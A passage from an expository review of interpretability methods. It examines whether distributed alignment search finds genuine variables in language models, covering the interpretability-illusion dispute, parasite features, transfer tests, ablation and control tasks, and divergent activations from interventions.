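Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept most of the measurements but dispute what they mean. (Atticus Geiger, first author of the original DAS paper, signed this reply and is also a co-author of the 2024 conference version of the paper it criticises.)

#### Can a good direction have a disconnected part?

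Their main objection is that a faithful subspace can have a disconnected part too. Inputs make activations vary along many directions, and there's no reason for this variation to avoid the directions that later layers ignore. In the three-neuron network, they apply the removal test to the third neuron, which everyone agrees carries the number. Its direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a disconnected part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a remainder (0, 0.4, 0.2). With a base of 1 and a source of 5, swapping along the remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains and the test would reject the correct subspace.

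This figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues describe swapping along the subspace that the remainder spans, which means rescaling it to length 1. Wu and colleagues expected the rescaling to make the third neuron look even worse, but it restores the neuron's full effect. The activation becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. The illusory direction also recovers its full effect, because only one direction in this network affects the output and both remainders lie along it. The removal test therefore can't distinguish the two here, which supports the broader objection, though not by the published calculation. GPT-2's MLP has 768 directions that affect the output, so this coincidence doesn't apply to the main experiment.

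#### Is 4.2% a failure or a partial effect?

Wu and colleagues interpret an IIA of 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure, since GPT-2 solves 91.6% of the sentences. In their replication, DAS reached an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They also object to the logit measure because a swap can halve the logit difference without changing the model's answer. This happens, for example, when the probabilities of the two names change from 50.5% and 49.5% to 50.25% and 49.75%.

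Makelov and colleagues chose the measure because several components often share a job. Four heads write the position and three do most of the reading, so one component could be responsible for half of the effect and never change an answer by itself. Another result from the replication supports this reasoning. DAS had an IIA of 0% on each individual attention head in layer 8, including the two that earlier research had identified as carrying the position, and below 20% on those two together. An IIA near zero therefore doesn't show that a component has no role.

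Wu and colleagues have a stronger case in their reply against a second experiment, on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues trained directions in GPT2-XL that made the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", and these also stopped working without their disconnected part. But they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and scored it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to return the source's answer, and Wu and colleagues expect it to fail on any other fact. A transfer test would probably have caught these directions, unlike the one for names.

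#### What remains in dispute

The two groups agree on where DAS works well in GPT-2. They disagree about whether a swap that relies on a disconnected part is an illusion or, as Wu and colleagues argue, a simple fact about how the network represents things.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a part of the network. In the three-neuron example, rotating the coordinates makes the illusory direction look like the one that carries the number, and Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction there is artificial. For GPT-2, they concede that the MLP could contain two subspaces that both carry the name position but normally cancel out, so that a swap would disturb one and leave the other. They think this is unlikely, because the same cancellation would have to occur in practically every MLP between a component that writes a feature and one that reads it, and because random weights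 produce the effect too. Their argument assumes that heads and MLPs are meaningful units. Anyone who accepts explanations that mix activations from different components has less reason to call the direction illusory.

### Parasite features

In the name task, both sides could agree that the model has the hypothesised variable somewhere. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, study a worse case, in which the hypothesis itself is false. Their definitions involve two directions:

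- A **discriminative direction** separates the inputs by some feature. Inputs with the feature all lie above a positive threshold along it, and inputs without the feature all lie below the matching negative threshold.
- A **steering direction** controls some output behaviour. The model shows the behaviour whenever the activation is above a positive threshold along this direction, and the opposite behaviour whenever it is below the negative one.

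An alignment map finds a parasite feature when it uses a discriminative direction to move activations along a steering direction that is causally independent of the discriminative one. The discriminative direction can still affect the output, since it may carry a real feature that the model uses for something else, such as gender for choosing pronouns. The steering direction need not be dormant. On this account, the illusion in GPT-2 is a special case.

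"Causally independent" has no formal definition here. Sutter and colleagues offer two conditions they think are generally sufficient. One is that the features are conceptually unrelated in the training data, like a subject's gender and a verb's number. The other is that moving along the discriminative direction doesn't affect the boundary that the steering direction sets. Neither condition is necessary, so deciding whether a subspace is a parasite can require judgement.

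Their thought experiment starts with a model that matches verbs to subjects correctly and adds one neuron to a layer. The neuron is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, and it has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one on every input. But swapping activations along a direction at 45 degrees between this neuron and the model's verb-number direction lets gender control the verb.

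#### The theorem

The theorem concerns invertible linear maps, which can stretch the activation space as well as rotate it. A rotation has to read the difference between source and base along the same direction in which it writes the change. A general linear map can separate the two:

h' = h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] w,

where r is the reading direction and w is the writing direction. The map can read gender along r and write mostly to the verb along w, as strongly as it likes.

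The theorem has three conditions:

1. A steering direction exists for the output behaviour.
2. A discriminative direction exists for the input feature.
3. The classes are far enough apart, and each class is compact enough, for one strength of edit to suit all pairs. The two directions also can't lie along the same line.

If these conditions hold, some invertible linear map gives an IIA of 100%, whether or not the model connects the feature to the behaviour. Unlike the earlier theorem on unrestricted maps, this one requires only suitable geometry, not a lookup table.

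The third condition can be written as a range. Let κ be the distance that the edit moves along the steering direction for each unit of difference along the discriminative one. Then κ has to satisfy

(M + s) / 2D < κ < G / S.

D and s are the discriminative and steering thresholds. M is the largest absolute steering component of any unedited activation, and G is the smallest distance of any unedited activation from a steering threshold. S is the largest difference along the discriminative direction between two inputs of the same class. The lower limit makes the edit strong enough to change the answer for every pair of opposite classes, while the upper limit keeps small differences within a class from changing the answer.

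In the two-coordinate example, suppose the first coordinate varies between 1.9 and 2.1 for women and between −2.1 and −1.9 for men, and the steering threshold is 0.1. Then D is about 1.9, S = 0.2, M = 0.5 and G = 0.4, so κ can be anything from about 0.16 to 2. The swap along (1, 1)/√2 has κ = 0.5, which is within this range. After the shift of −3, M = 3.5 and G = 3.4, and the range becomes roughly 0.95 to 17. The old swap is now too weak, but a linear map with κ = 1.5 would work in both templates. Allowing the map to stretch makes a spurious map easier to find and can also make it more likely to transfer.

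A rotation can't amplify the edit, and κ never exceeds 0.5 when the directions are perpendicular. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations, but under stricter conditions. Their theorem requires the distance between the classes to exceed the whole range of the steering component. This condition holds in the original example but not after the shift.

#### From gender to verb number

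In the first experiment, the researchers tried to make gender control the verb in Pythia-1B. Under the false rule, "The man next to the counter" takes "is" and "The woman next to the counter" takes "are". Every subject is singular, so a competent model never follows the rule. The researchers swapped at the last token of the subject, trained on 400 pairs of sentences and tested on 50 held-out pairs.

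One experiment compared ordinary one-dimensional DAS with a slightly more flexible map called rotation+linear, which rotates the activation, applies an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates only, and swaps the first of these. The more flexible map had a strong effect in many layers of Pythia-1B, most of all in layer 4. Rotation alone had a smaller but noticeable effect.

In other models, the advantage of the flexible map varied. At the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the log odds-ratio was 2.83 for rotation+linear and 2.03 for rotation alone. In GPT2-Medium, rotation alone did slightly better, with 2.53 against 2.46. A score of 2.53 means that the swap multiplied the odds of the wrong verb form by about 12.5, so ordinary DAS can also produce a sizeable spurious effect.

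#### The carry in Llama

Researchers had already proposed the carry as a plausible variable, whereas nobody would seriously propose that gender decides the number of a verb. Ordinary DAS had done poorly on the carry in Llama-3.1 8B, so a natural next step would be to try a slightly more flexible map.

Sutter and colleagues did this with 34,400 training pairs and 1,000 held-out ones. The rotation+linear map now controlled the answer well, and worked best at layer 20. A researcher who stopped there could have reported that Llama carries the one, and that earlier work had missed this because its maps were too simple.

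#### Do parasites work on new inputs?

In both main tasks, the held-out pairs follow the same construction as the training pairs. A sentiment task in the appendices comes closer to a transfer test. The model reads a description with two adjectives, such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding", and has to label the overall sentiment "positive" or "negative". The label should depend on the adjectives, but the researchers trained a map to make it depend on the topic instead, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative.

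The test used nouns and adjectives that never occurred in training, such as "festival" and "buffet" instead of "movie" and "dinner". When the source and base had different topics, the log odds-ratio was still 3.6 at layer 22 of Llama-3.1 8B, so the swap multiplied the odds of the target answer over the other by about 37. New vocabulary didn't expose the parasite, presumably because the model groups words for food and words for entertainment. New names had been enough to expose the flexible maps on a random Pythia model, which has no such groups.

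The new words were tested in the same sentence template, and none of the experiments or appendices tests a parasite on a different one. We should expect many parasites to still work there, given the geometry. A model that handles gender and verb number well will represent both in most English sentences, so a parasite built from them depends on two general variables. It would fail where the margin grows too large or the gap shrinks, but no one has measured how often that happens.

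### Checks that transfer does not replace

A transfer test repeats the same swap on new inputs, so it provides no new information about how the swap works. Other checks do provide such information, as the carry in Llama shows.

#### The geometry of the two directions

Only two coordinates of the rotation+linear map matter, so Sutter and colleagues could plot them on a plane. They chose points across the plane, moved a random test prompt to each one, and recorded how the model's output changed. They then marked where the unedited prompts lie.

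For a genuine variable, each class of prompts should lie in the region that produces that class's output. This held for ordinary number agreement in Pythia-1B, the faithful contrast case. At layer 2, where the log odds-ratio was 4.3, singular and plural subjects each lay in their own region, so the discriminative and steering directions could align.

In the two spurious cases, by contrast, the prompts formed two clusters along one diagonal, but both clusters lay in an area where the output didn't change. The output changed only at opposite ends of the other diagonal. For gender, both clusters had to give the same output, because the model answers in the singular for all the prompts. The carry result is more informative, because if those coordinates held a genuine carry, moving a problem without a carry to where the problems with a carry lie should have added ten, and it didn't.

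The two-coordinate example works the same way. Swapping only along (1, 1)/√2 gives (0, 1.5) and flips the verb. Swapping both coordinates moves the base to the source's position, (2, −0.5), and the verb stays "is". A simple version of the check is therefore to widen the swap to include both directions. The effect of a genuine variable should persist, unless the wider swap also brings in other content. The whole-MLP swap in GPT-2 did this for an entire component, and the effect disappeared.

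#### Ablation

A swap shows that a subspace is sufficient to change the answer, and removing the subspace tests whether it is also necessary. Without the two dimensions found for the carry, Llama's accuracy on addition was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces at the same layer gave 99.12% ± 0.13 over ten trials.

The drop is slightly larger than for random subspaces, but it is only about 3 problems in 1,000. If the model had depended on this subspace for the carry, we would expect far more errors, because nearly half of two-digit sums have a carry and a model without that information would often get the carry wrong.

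Sutter and colleagues call this strong evidence but not proof, because language models can compensate when a component is missing. The carry might also be stored in several places, any one of which is enough. Ablation isn't possible for the gender task, because the model has no performance on the false rule that ablation could reduce.

#### Tasks the model cannot be performing

The third check is to run the same search, with the same kind of map, for a variable the model can't have. The gender task is one example. Arora and colleagues ran this check for single directions, using control tasks that tied a noun's gender to words like "dog" and "give".

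For addition, Sutter and colleagues kept the carry as the input feature but trained maps to make it shift the answer by 1, by 2 and so on up to 9, instead of by 10. No sensible method of addition uses a carry this way, yet each map worked in at least 96.6% of cases. Success with a shift of 10 is therefore weak evidence for a carry variable, because the search would have succeeded with almost any number.

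Llama may still have a carry variable in some other form, but the control removes the reason to believe this subspace represents the carry.

Impossible tasks could also improve the transfer test. A subspace that makes the carry worth seven is spurious by design, so researchers could freeze many such subspaces and test them on new wordings, formats and languages. The share that still worked would be a direct estimate of how often spurious subspaces pass.

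## Can a genuine variable fail the test?

A genuine variable can fail a transfer test because the result also depends on the one learned subspace, the one layer and token, and the one kind of swap being tested, and on how well the model does the new task. A problem with any of these can make the swaps fail even if the model computes the variable.

### The model gets the new task wrong

The simplest reason a genuine variable might fail is that the model can't do the task on the new inputs. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* used questions about months, hours, weekdays and musical notes. In one, the model has to complete a date that is as long after May 13 as March 13 is after January 13, so the right continuation is "July". Qwen-2.5-7B completed 89.5% of the questions about notes correctly but only 75.4% of those about weekdays. Even a good swap from notes to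 weekdays might therefore succeed only about 75% of the time. Normalising by task accuracy allows for this.

A variable can be present even when accuracy is low. In the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers kept only the average of the last token's activation and a component that carries the answer. The model then did better than before. For some of the questions it normally got wrong, the activation must have contained the right answer, and other parts of the activation presumably interfered with it.

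### The variable is at another token or layer

A longer sentence can change where the model stores a variable. In the English filler–gap study by Boguraev and colleagues, directions learned on single clauses lost much of their effect at "said" in a two-clause sentence, then recovered by the final verb. Testing only at "said" would have suggested that the variable was gone.

An edit may also work at only a few layers. In the date questions, Llama first computes the gap between the two given months. Editing this gap at the last token had the most effect on the answer at layers 15 to 17 and much less from layer 18, where the model had begun to represent the answer. If a new kind of prompt delayed the calculation by three layers, a subspace frozen at layer 15 could fail the test even though the model still computed the gap.

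The remedy is to try the frozen subspace at other tokens and layers. However, 32 layers and 10 tokens give 320 locations, and the best of 320 scores will be high partly by luck. It is safer to choose the location using half of the new examples and report its score on the other half.

### The model uses a different mechanism there

A model can also solve the same task in different ways on different inputs. An average IIA hides this. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, introduced a method for finding the inputs on which the swaps work:

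1. Keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate alignment with DAS or whole-vector swaps.
3. Link two inputs if swapping from each into the other gives the predicted answer both times.
4. Search for a large group of inputs, called a bucket, in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked. An exact search would take too long, so the algorithm grows a group from each of the ten inputs with the most links and keeps the largest.
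5. Train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong in the bucket.

#### Position works at the ends of a list

In one experiment, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct received ten statements like "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the position of the relevant statement, then retrieves the answer from there. If the question is about the second statement in the base prompt and the tenth in the source prompt, the edited model should give the answer from the base prompt's tenth statement.

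The model was over 98% accurate, but only 24% of the pairs were linked. Most questions in the bucket were about the first three statements or the last one, while most questions about the fourth to ninth fell outside it. This confirmed a pattern earlier researchers had found by plotting the score for each position.

Such a bucket is unlikely to arise by chance. If 24% of the pairs among 1,000 inputs were linked at random, the largest fully linked group would have only about ten members. The result also held for new inputs. When a classifier selected these inputs by position, 90% of swaps worked, and 81% of pairs worked in both directions. Using features from a sparse autoencoder (a network that splits activations into many rarely active features) raised these figures to 98% and 97%.

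An alignment trained on the first three statements would therefore do badly in a transfer test on the middle ones. The failure would show that position doesn't control the answer there in the same way, but the variable would still be genuine for the first three.

#### The right subspace under the wrong name

In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2 Small to compute (P and Q) or R, where P, Q and R are simple comparisons between items in the prompt. They deliberately started with an overly simple hypothesis that had only one variable, for the final answer. DAS found a subspace at an early token with an IIA of about 78%.

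The method separated the inputs by whether "P and Q" was true. When it is false, the final answer equals R, so a subspace that stores R will look like one that stores the answer. We can check this explanation by working out what such a subspace should score. A swap goes wrong only if R is false in the source and the two inputs differ on "P and Q". With P, Q and R each true half the time, and random pairs, this happens with probability

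½ × 2 × ¼ × ¾ = 0.19,

which gives an IIA of 81%, close to the score that DAS achieved. A separate search also found R at the same token and layer.

The researchers then repeated the method for "P and Q" and found P as a component of it. This recovered the whole algorithm and ruled out the equivalent formula "(P or R) and (Q or R)". The apparent answer variable, which worked on only some inputs, was the general variable R with the wrong label.

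#### Buckets need a baseline

When "P and Q" is true, the final answer is always true, so an edit that does nothing gets a perfect score among those inputs. The same problem affects a third experiment, on the language spoken in a city. A multi-task DAS subspace in Llama-3.1-8B had an IIA of only 14.3%, but about 98% of swaps worked within two groups, mainly English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities.

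Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace preserves a few coarse language clusters. But swapping the language between two English-speaking cities shouldn't change anything, so an edit with no effect would also succeed there. Such an edit would produce one cluster for each language, with the largest clusters for the most common languages, so these clusters are poor evidence for a language variable that works locally. The list experiment provides much stronger evidence because its cluster contains several positions, and swaps between them have to change the answer.

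### The same variable has different directions

A model may use the same variable in two contexts but store it in different directions. The date study looked for this by separating information about the gap from information about the answer in the last token's activation.

Let A, B and C be the three given months, so that the answer is D = C + (B − A), counting past December if necessary. The researchers ran all 12 × 12 × 12 combinations and split each activation φ into averages and remainders:

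- **The two-way term**, h_AB = (average of φ over C) − μ − h_A − h_B. This is what depends on A and B jointly, after subtracting the overall average μ and the separate effects of A and B. In the middle layers, it varied mainly with the gap B − A.
- **The three-way term**, h_ABC. This is what remains after subtracting the average, all the separate effects and all the two-way terms. From about layer 18 in Llama-3.1-8B, it varied mainly with the answer.

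Deleting the two-way term at layer 15 reduced accuracy and prevented the three-way term from forming normally at layer 18, so the model evidently builds the answer from the gap. The subspaces come from these averages, not from DAS, so they were not chosen by training on the model's outputs.

#### Direct transfer

The transfer test replaced a term in one domain with its counterpart from another, such as the two-way term for January and March with the one for 1 o'clock and 3 o'clock. The two domains must have cycles of equal length, as months and hours do (12 each), or weekdays and notes (7 each).

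Across seven models with 3 to 24 billion parameters, the two-way term usually recovered part of the accuracy lost by deletion, but it didn't transfer equally well in both directions. In the Llama models, moving it from months to hours reduced accuracy below the unedited level, while moving it from hours to months raised accuracy. The three-way term transferred much less consistently. It helped when moved between months and hours in the Llama models, but in most other cases it was little better than deletion.

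One plausible reason is that a gap of two is the same in every domain, but the answer is a different word in each. A component that carries the answer in a late layer must lead to "July" in one domain and "7" in another.

#### Transfer after alignment

The researchers then aligned the subspaces before making the transplant:

1. They divided ten versions of the prompt, with different names, nouns and dates, into seven for training and three for testing.
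2. In each domain, they found the N − 1 directions that captured most of the term's variation, where N is the length of the cycle. This gives 11 directions for months and hours and 6 for weekdays and notes.
3. They found the orthogonal matrix R that brought matching combinations closest together, by minimising ‖Z₂R − Z₁‖². Here Z₁ and Z₂ hold the terms' coordinates in the two domains.
4. They used R to translate the terms from the three test versions, then transplanted them.

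Alignment improved transfer for both terms, and much more for the three-way term, though that improvement still varied between models and domains. The paper plots accuracy by layer but gives no overall figure for the gain. These results support its suggestion that different directions explain part of the earlier failure. A researcher who had tried only direct transfer could have wrongly concluded that the domains had nothing in common at that stage.

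### How much freedom may re-alignment have?

If the re-alignment is flexible enough, it becomes a new fit and the transfer test no longer tests transfer. The date study uses a fairly restricted rotation, an 11 × 11 orthogonal matrix with 55 free parameters, compared with the millions in a DAS rotation of a whole layer. The study's rotation is also fitted without using the model's outputs, so it can't learn to steer them directly.

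But the rotation's training data includes every combination of months and hours. The three test versions change only the name, noun and date, so they don't show whether a rotation fitted on some months would work for others.

Alignment would also work just as well with hours and months paired at random if the 12 answers in each domain were all equally far apart. Twelve such points span 11 dimensions, and some rotation or reflection can match them to another such set in any order. The real arrangement is probably more restrictive, because the terms are cyclic. If the answers were evenly spaced around a circle, only 24 of the 479 million possible pairings would fit.

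Two controls would help settle this. One is to repeat the alignment with randomly paired answers, which should fail if the domains share a structure. The other is to fit the rotation on eight months and test it on the other four. Eight answers can't determine every part of an 11-dimensional rotation, so the second control would need a smaller subspace, such as the plane of the circle.

#### What preserves a variable's meaning

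Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, proved which invertible changes to a representation are guaranteed to preserve the variables in it. They start from an exact causal abstraction in which each high-level variable has its own block of coordinates. Any invertible change within a block preserves the abstraction, and so does reordering the coordinates, as long as the researcher tracks which ones belong to which variable. Every other invertible change breaks at least one abstraction built on the same blocks.

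Their example uses two binary variables, x₁ and x₂, and replaces x₁ with y₁, which is 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ and 0 if they match. This loses no information, but setting x₁ to 0 now means copying the value of x₂ into y₁ rather than setting one coordinate to a fixed value.

The theorem supports re-alignment within a subspace and counts against maps that mix one variable's subspace with another's. However, it assumes that the researcher already knows which blocks carry which variable, which is what a transfer test is supposed to determine. If we allow any invertible map within a block and supply the labels, we can match a true-or-false variable for the carry to one for the subject's gender. The existence of a map therefore doesn't prove that two blocks carry the same variable, although a map can preserve meaning when they do.

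Zaghw and colleagues also moved edits between small networks trained separately on the same artificial data, fitting a simple linear map with an offset for each block. Four of ten additional networks reconstructed the data well enough to use. The edits worked in all four, with normalised errors of 0.009 to 0.012, compared with about 0.007 in the original network. This is encouraging for restricted maps, but the networks' architecture matched the process that generated the data.

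### The subspace includes more than the variable

DAS can learn a direction that is mostly right but includes a component that is harmless only in training. Suppose the sign of an activation's first coordinate is the carry, and the second coordinate reflects the type of question. In training, every question has the same type, so the second coordinate is always 0. DAS learns the direction (0.8, 0.6), which is about 37 degrees from the carry's direction, (1, 0).

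| Context | Base | Source | After the swap | Carry changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.28, 0.96) | Yes |
| New | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | (−0.68, 1.24) | No |

In training, the source minus the base is (2, 0), and the swap moves the first coordinate far enough to change its sign. In the new context, the difference is (2, −2), so the second coordinate partly cancels the first and the edit is too small to change the sign. IIA could fall from 100% to 0% even though the model still stores the carry in the same place.

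Training on several contexts would expose this problem, because the extra component would then cause errors that training could correct. The risk may be greater with Boundless DAS, because it gave each variable in Alpaca hundreds of directions, which leaves room for content that matters only in other contexts.

### Swaps can create unnatural activations

Another problem is that the DAS training objective rewards the predicted answer without checking whether the edited activation resembles any that the model produces by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* calls such unnatural activations divergent.

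Combining coordinates from two ordinary activations can produce one outside the natural distribution. Suppose the natural activations of one class fill a disc of radius r, with the source at (r, 0) and the base at (0, r) relative to its centre. Taking the first coordinate from the source and the second from the base gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, 1.41r from the centre. The paper proves that the only convex shapes that avoid this problem under every such swap are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. It also reports divergence in language models with all three common methods it tested, including Boundless DAS on the price task.

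#### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Divergence is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect later layers. For instance, if those layers depend only on a variable's sign, changing its value from 3 to 1 has no effect, even if 1 never occurs naturally with the rest of the activation. But an edit that leaves a layer's total output unchanged may still mislead someone who wants to know what each connection contributes.

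Divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that natural inputs leave inactive in that context. One of the paper's examples has a unit that adds the first two coordinates, subtracts the other two, and outputs the result only if it is positive:

| Activation | Coordinates | Unit's output |
|---|---|---|
| Natural, class A | (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 |
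| Natural, class B | (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 |
| First class B activation, edited towards A | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0.5 |

The edit adds the difference between the two classes' averages. It makes the network answer "A", as intended, but only through a unit that no natural member of class A activates.

The edited activation can then fail in a new context. The paper extends the network with a third answer, C, and a signal v that depends on the context. The edited network answers "A" when v is below 0.75 and "C" when it is above. The unedited network answers "C" only when v exceeds 1.25. At v = 0.9, the context doesn't change the unedited network's answer, but the edited network answers "C" instead of "A". A transfer test would fail because of this side effect of the edit, and the failure would provide no information about how the network normally distinguishes A from B.

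#### Distance is not a reliable warning

One possible way to detect this problem is to measure how unnatural an edited activation is. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested this idea by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the models behaved normally until a swap activated the pathways.

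On a pronoun-gender task, two standard distance measures had an AUC-ROC of 0.21 to 0.46 for detecting which successful swaps depended on a planted pathway. These scores are below chance, so those swaps tended to be closer to natural activations than the other successful swaps were.

When the hidden pathways were present during training and visible as unusual activity in single units, 81 to 100% of DAS's successes on this task relied mainly on them. This can cause a false failure, because DAS may find a fragile route even when a genuine variable is available. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers reduced the share of successes that relied mainly on hidden pathways from nearly all to under 5%.

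Planted pathways show what DAS can do, but they don't show how often it does this in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful swaps relied on abnormal activity in single units. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for subject–verb agreement at the last token, but only when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the genuine subspace. Their check can miss pathways in which each unit stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual.

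#### The counterfactual latent loss

One remedy is to train the edited activation to resemble natural ones. Suppose a swap should produce a price above the lower bound and below the upper bound. The researcher collects natural activations from prompts with those values and averages them to get a target, h_CL. The counterfactual latent loss compares the edited activation h' with this target:

Loss_CL = ½ ‖h' − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(h', h_CL).

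The first term penalises distance, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. Training minimises ε · Loss_CL + Loss_DAS, where ε sets the strength of the new loss, Loss_CL. On the Alpaca price task, small values of ε reduced divergence without lowering IIA.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* then tested whether this helps on unfamiliar inputs. It used small networks that classified artificial activations with two meaningful coordinates and 16 noise coordinates. A modified version of the loss, which compared only the variable's own subspace with the target, replaced the DAS loss entirely.

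On a first split of the classes, IIA was nearly the same with the DAS loss (99.7%) and the new loss (99.9%). But divergence, measured by how far the edited activations have to move to match the natural ones, was 0.032 with the DAS loss and 0.007 with the new one.

For the harder test, the researchers trained one network on a set of four closely spaced classes and another on a set of four widely spaced ones. They learned an alignment on one set and applied it to the other. Both sets use the same two meaningful coordinates, so a good alignment should transfer. The new loss gave higher IIA than the DAS loss.

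Across 30 alignments, greater divergence in training also predicted lower IIA after transfer. Each 0.1 increase in divergence was associated with a drop in IIA of about 3.4 percentage points, and divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA. The alignments came from three training methods, so the correlation may partly reflect other differences between the methods. The experiment shows that the training objective can cause a genuine variable to fail the test. It used tiny networks with known variables, so it doesn't show how often this happens in language models.

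Another limitation of the loss is that the researcher uses the hypothesised causal model to choose which natural activations to average for the target. If the hypothesis leaves out a distinction that matters, the average may mix activations that the network treats differently.

### Not real, or real and local?

Even after we've checked the location, the directions and the training objective, a variable may work in only one context. It is then unclear whether we should call it a real variable with a limited range or say that it isn't a variable of the model at all.

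The best argument that a genuine variable can't fail the test is that almost any subspace works on some set of inputs. If we may choose the set after seeing which swaps succeed, the claim that a subspace is a local variable can hardly be false. The claim also doesn't help us predict what the model will do on new inputs. In the logic task, someone could have settled for reporting that "final answer" is a real variable that works only when "P and Q" is false. Li and colleagues instead treated its limited range as a sign of error and found R, which works everywhere and explains why the wrong label sometimes fitted. On this view, a failure outside one context is a reason to keep looking for a better description.

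The best argument that a local variable can be real is that a mechanism doesn't have to run all the time to be part of a system. A heater that runs only in winter still controls the temperature in winter. A trained network may solve a task in several ways, and if it does, we would miss all of them by insisting on a single general variable. In the list task, position controls the answer for the first three statements and the last. Swaps between them change the answer in the predicted way, and a classifier can predict which new inputs this will work for. We couldn't explain these results if we denied that position is a variable there.

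Both sides could accept a local variable if its range can be stated without referring to which swaps succeeded. For example, the range could be "questions about the first three statements or the last", but not "the prompts on which the swap worked". Within that range, the variable should also hold up under the usual changes, such as new names and wording, and should beat an edit that does nothing.

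They could still disagree about how narrow the range may be. We can learn a lot about a model from a variable that works for every question about prices, even if it fails on dates. A variable that works only for a single sentence template may also be real, since the model could have learned something specific to that template. But a narrower range leaves fewer predictions to test, which makes it harder to distinguish a local variable from a fit to the training data.
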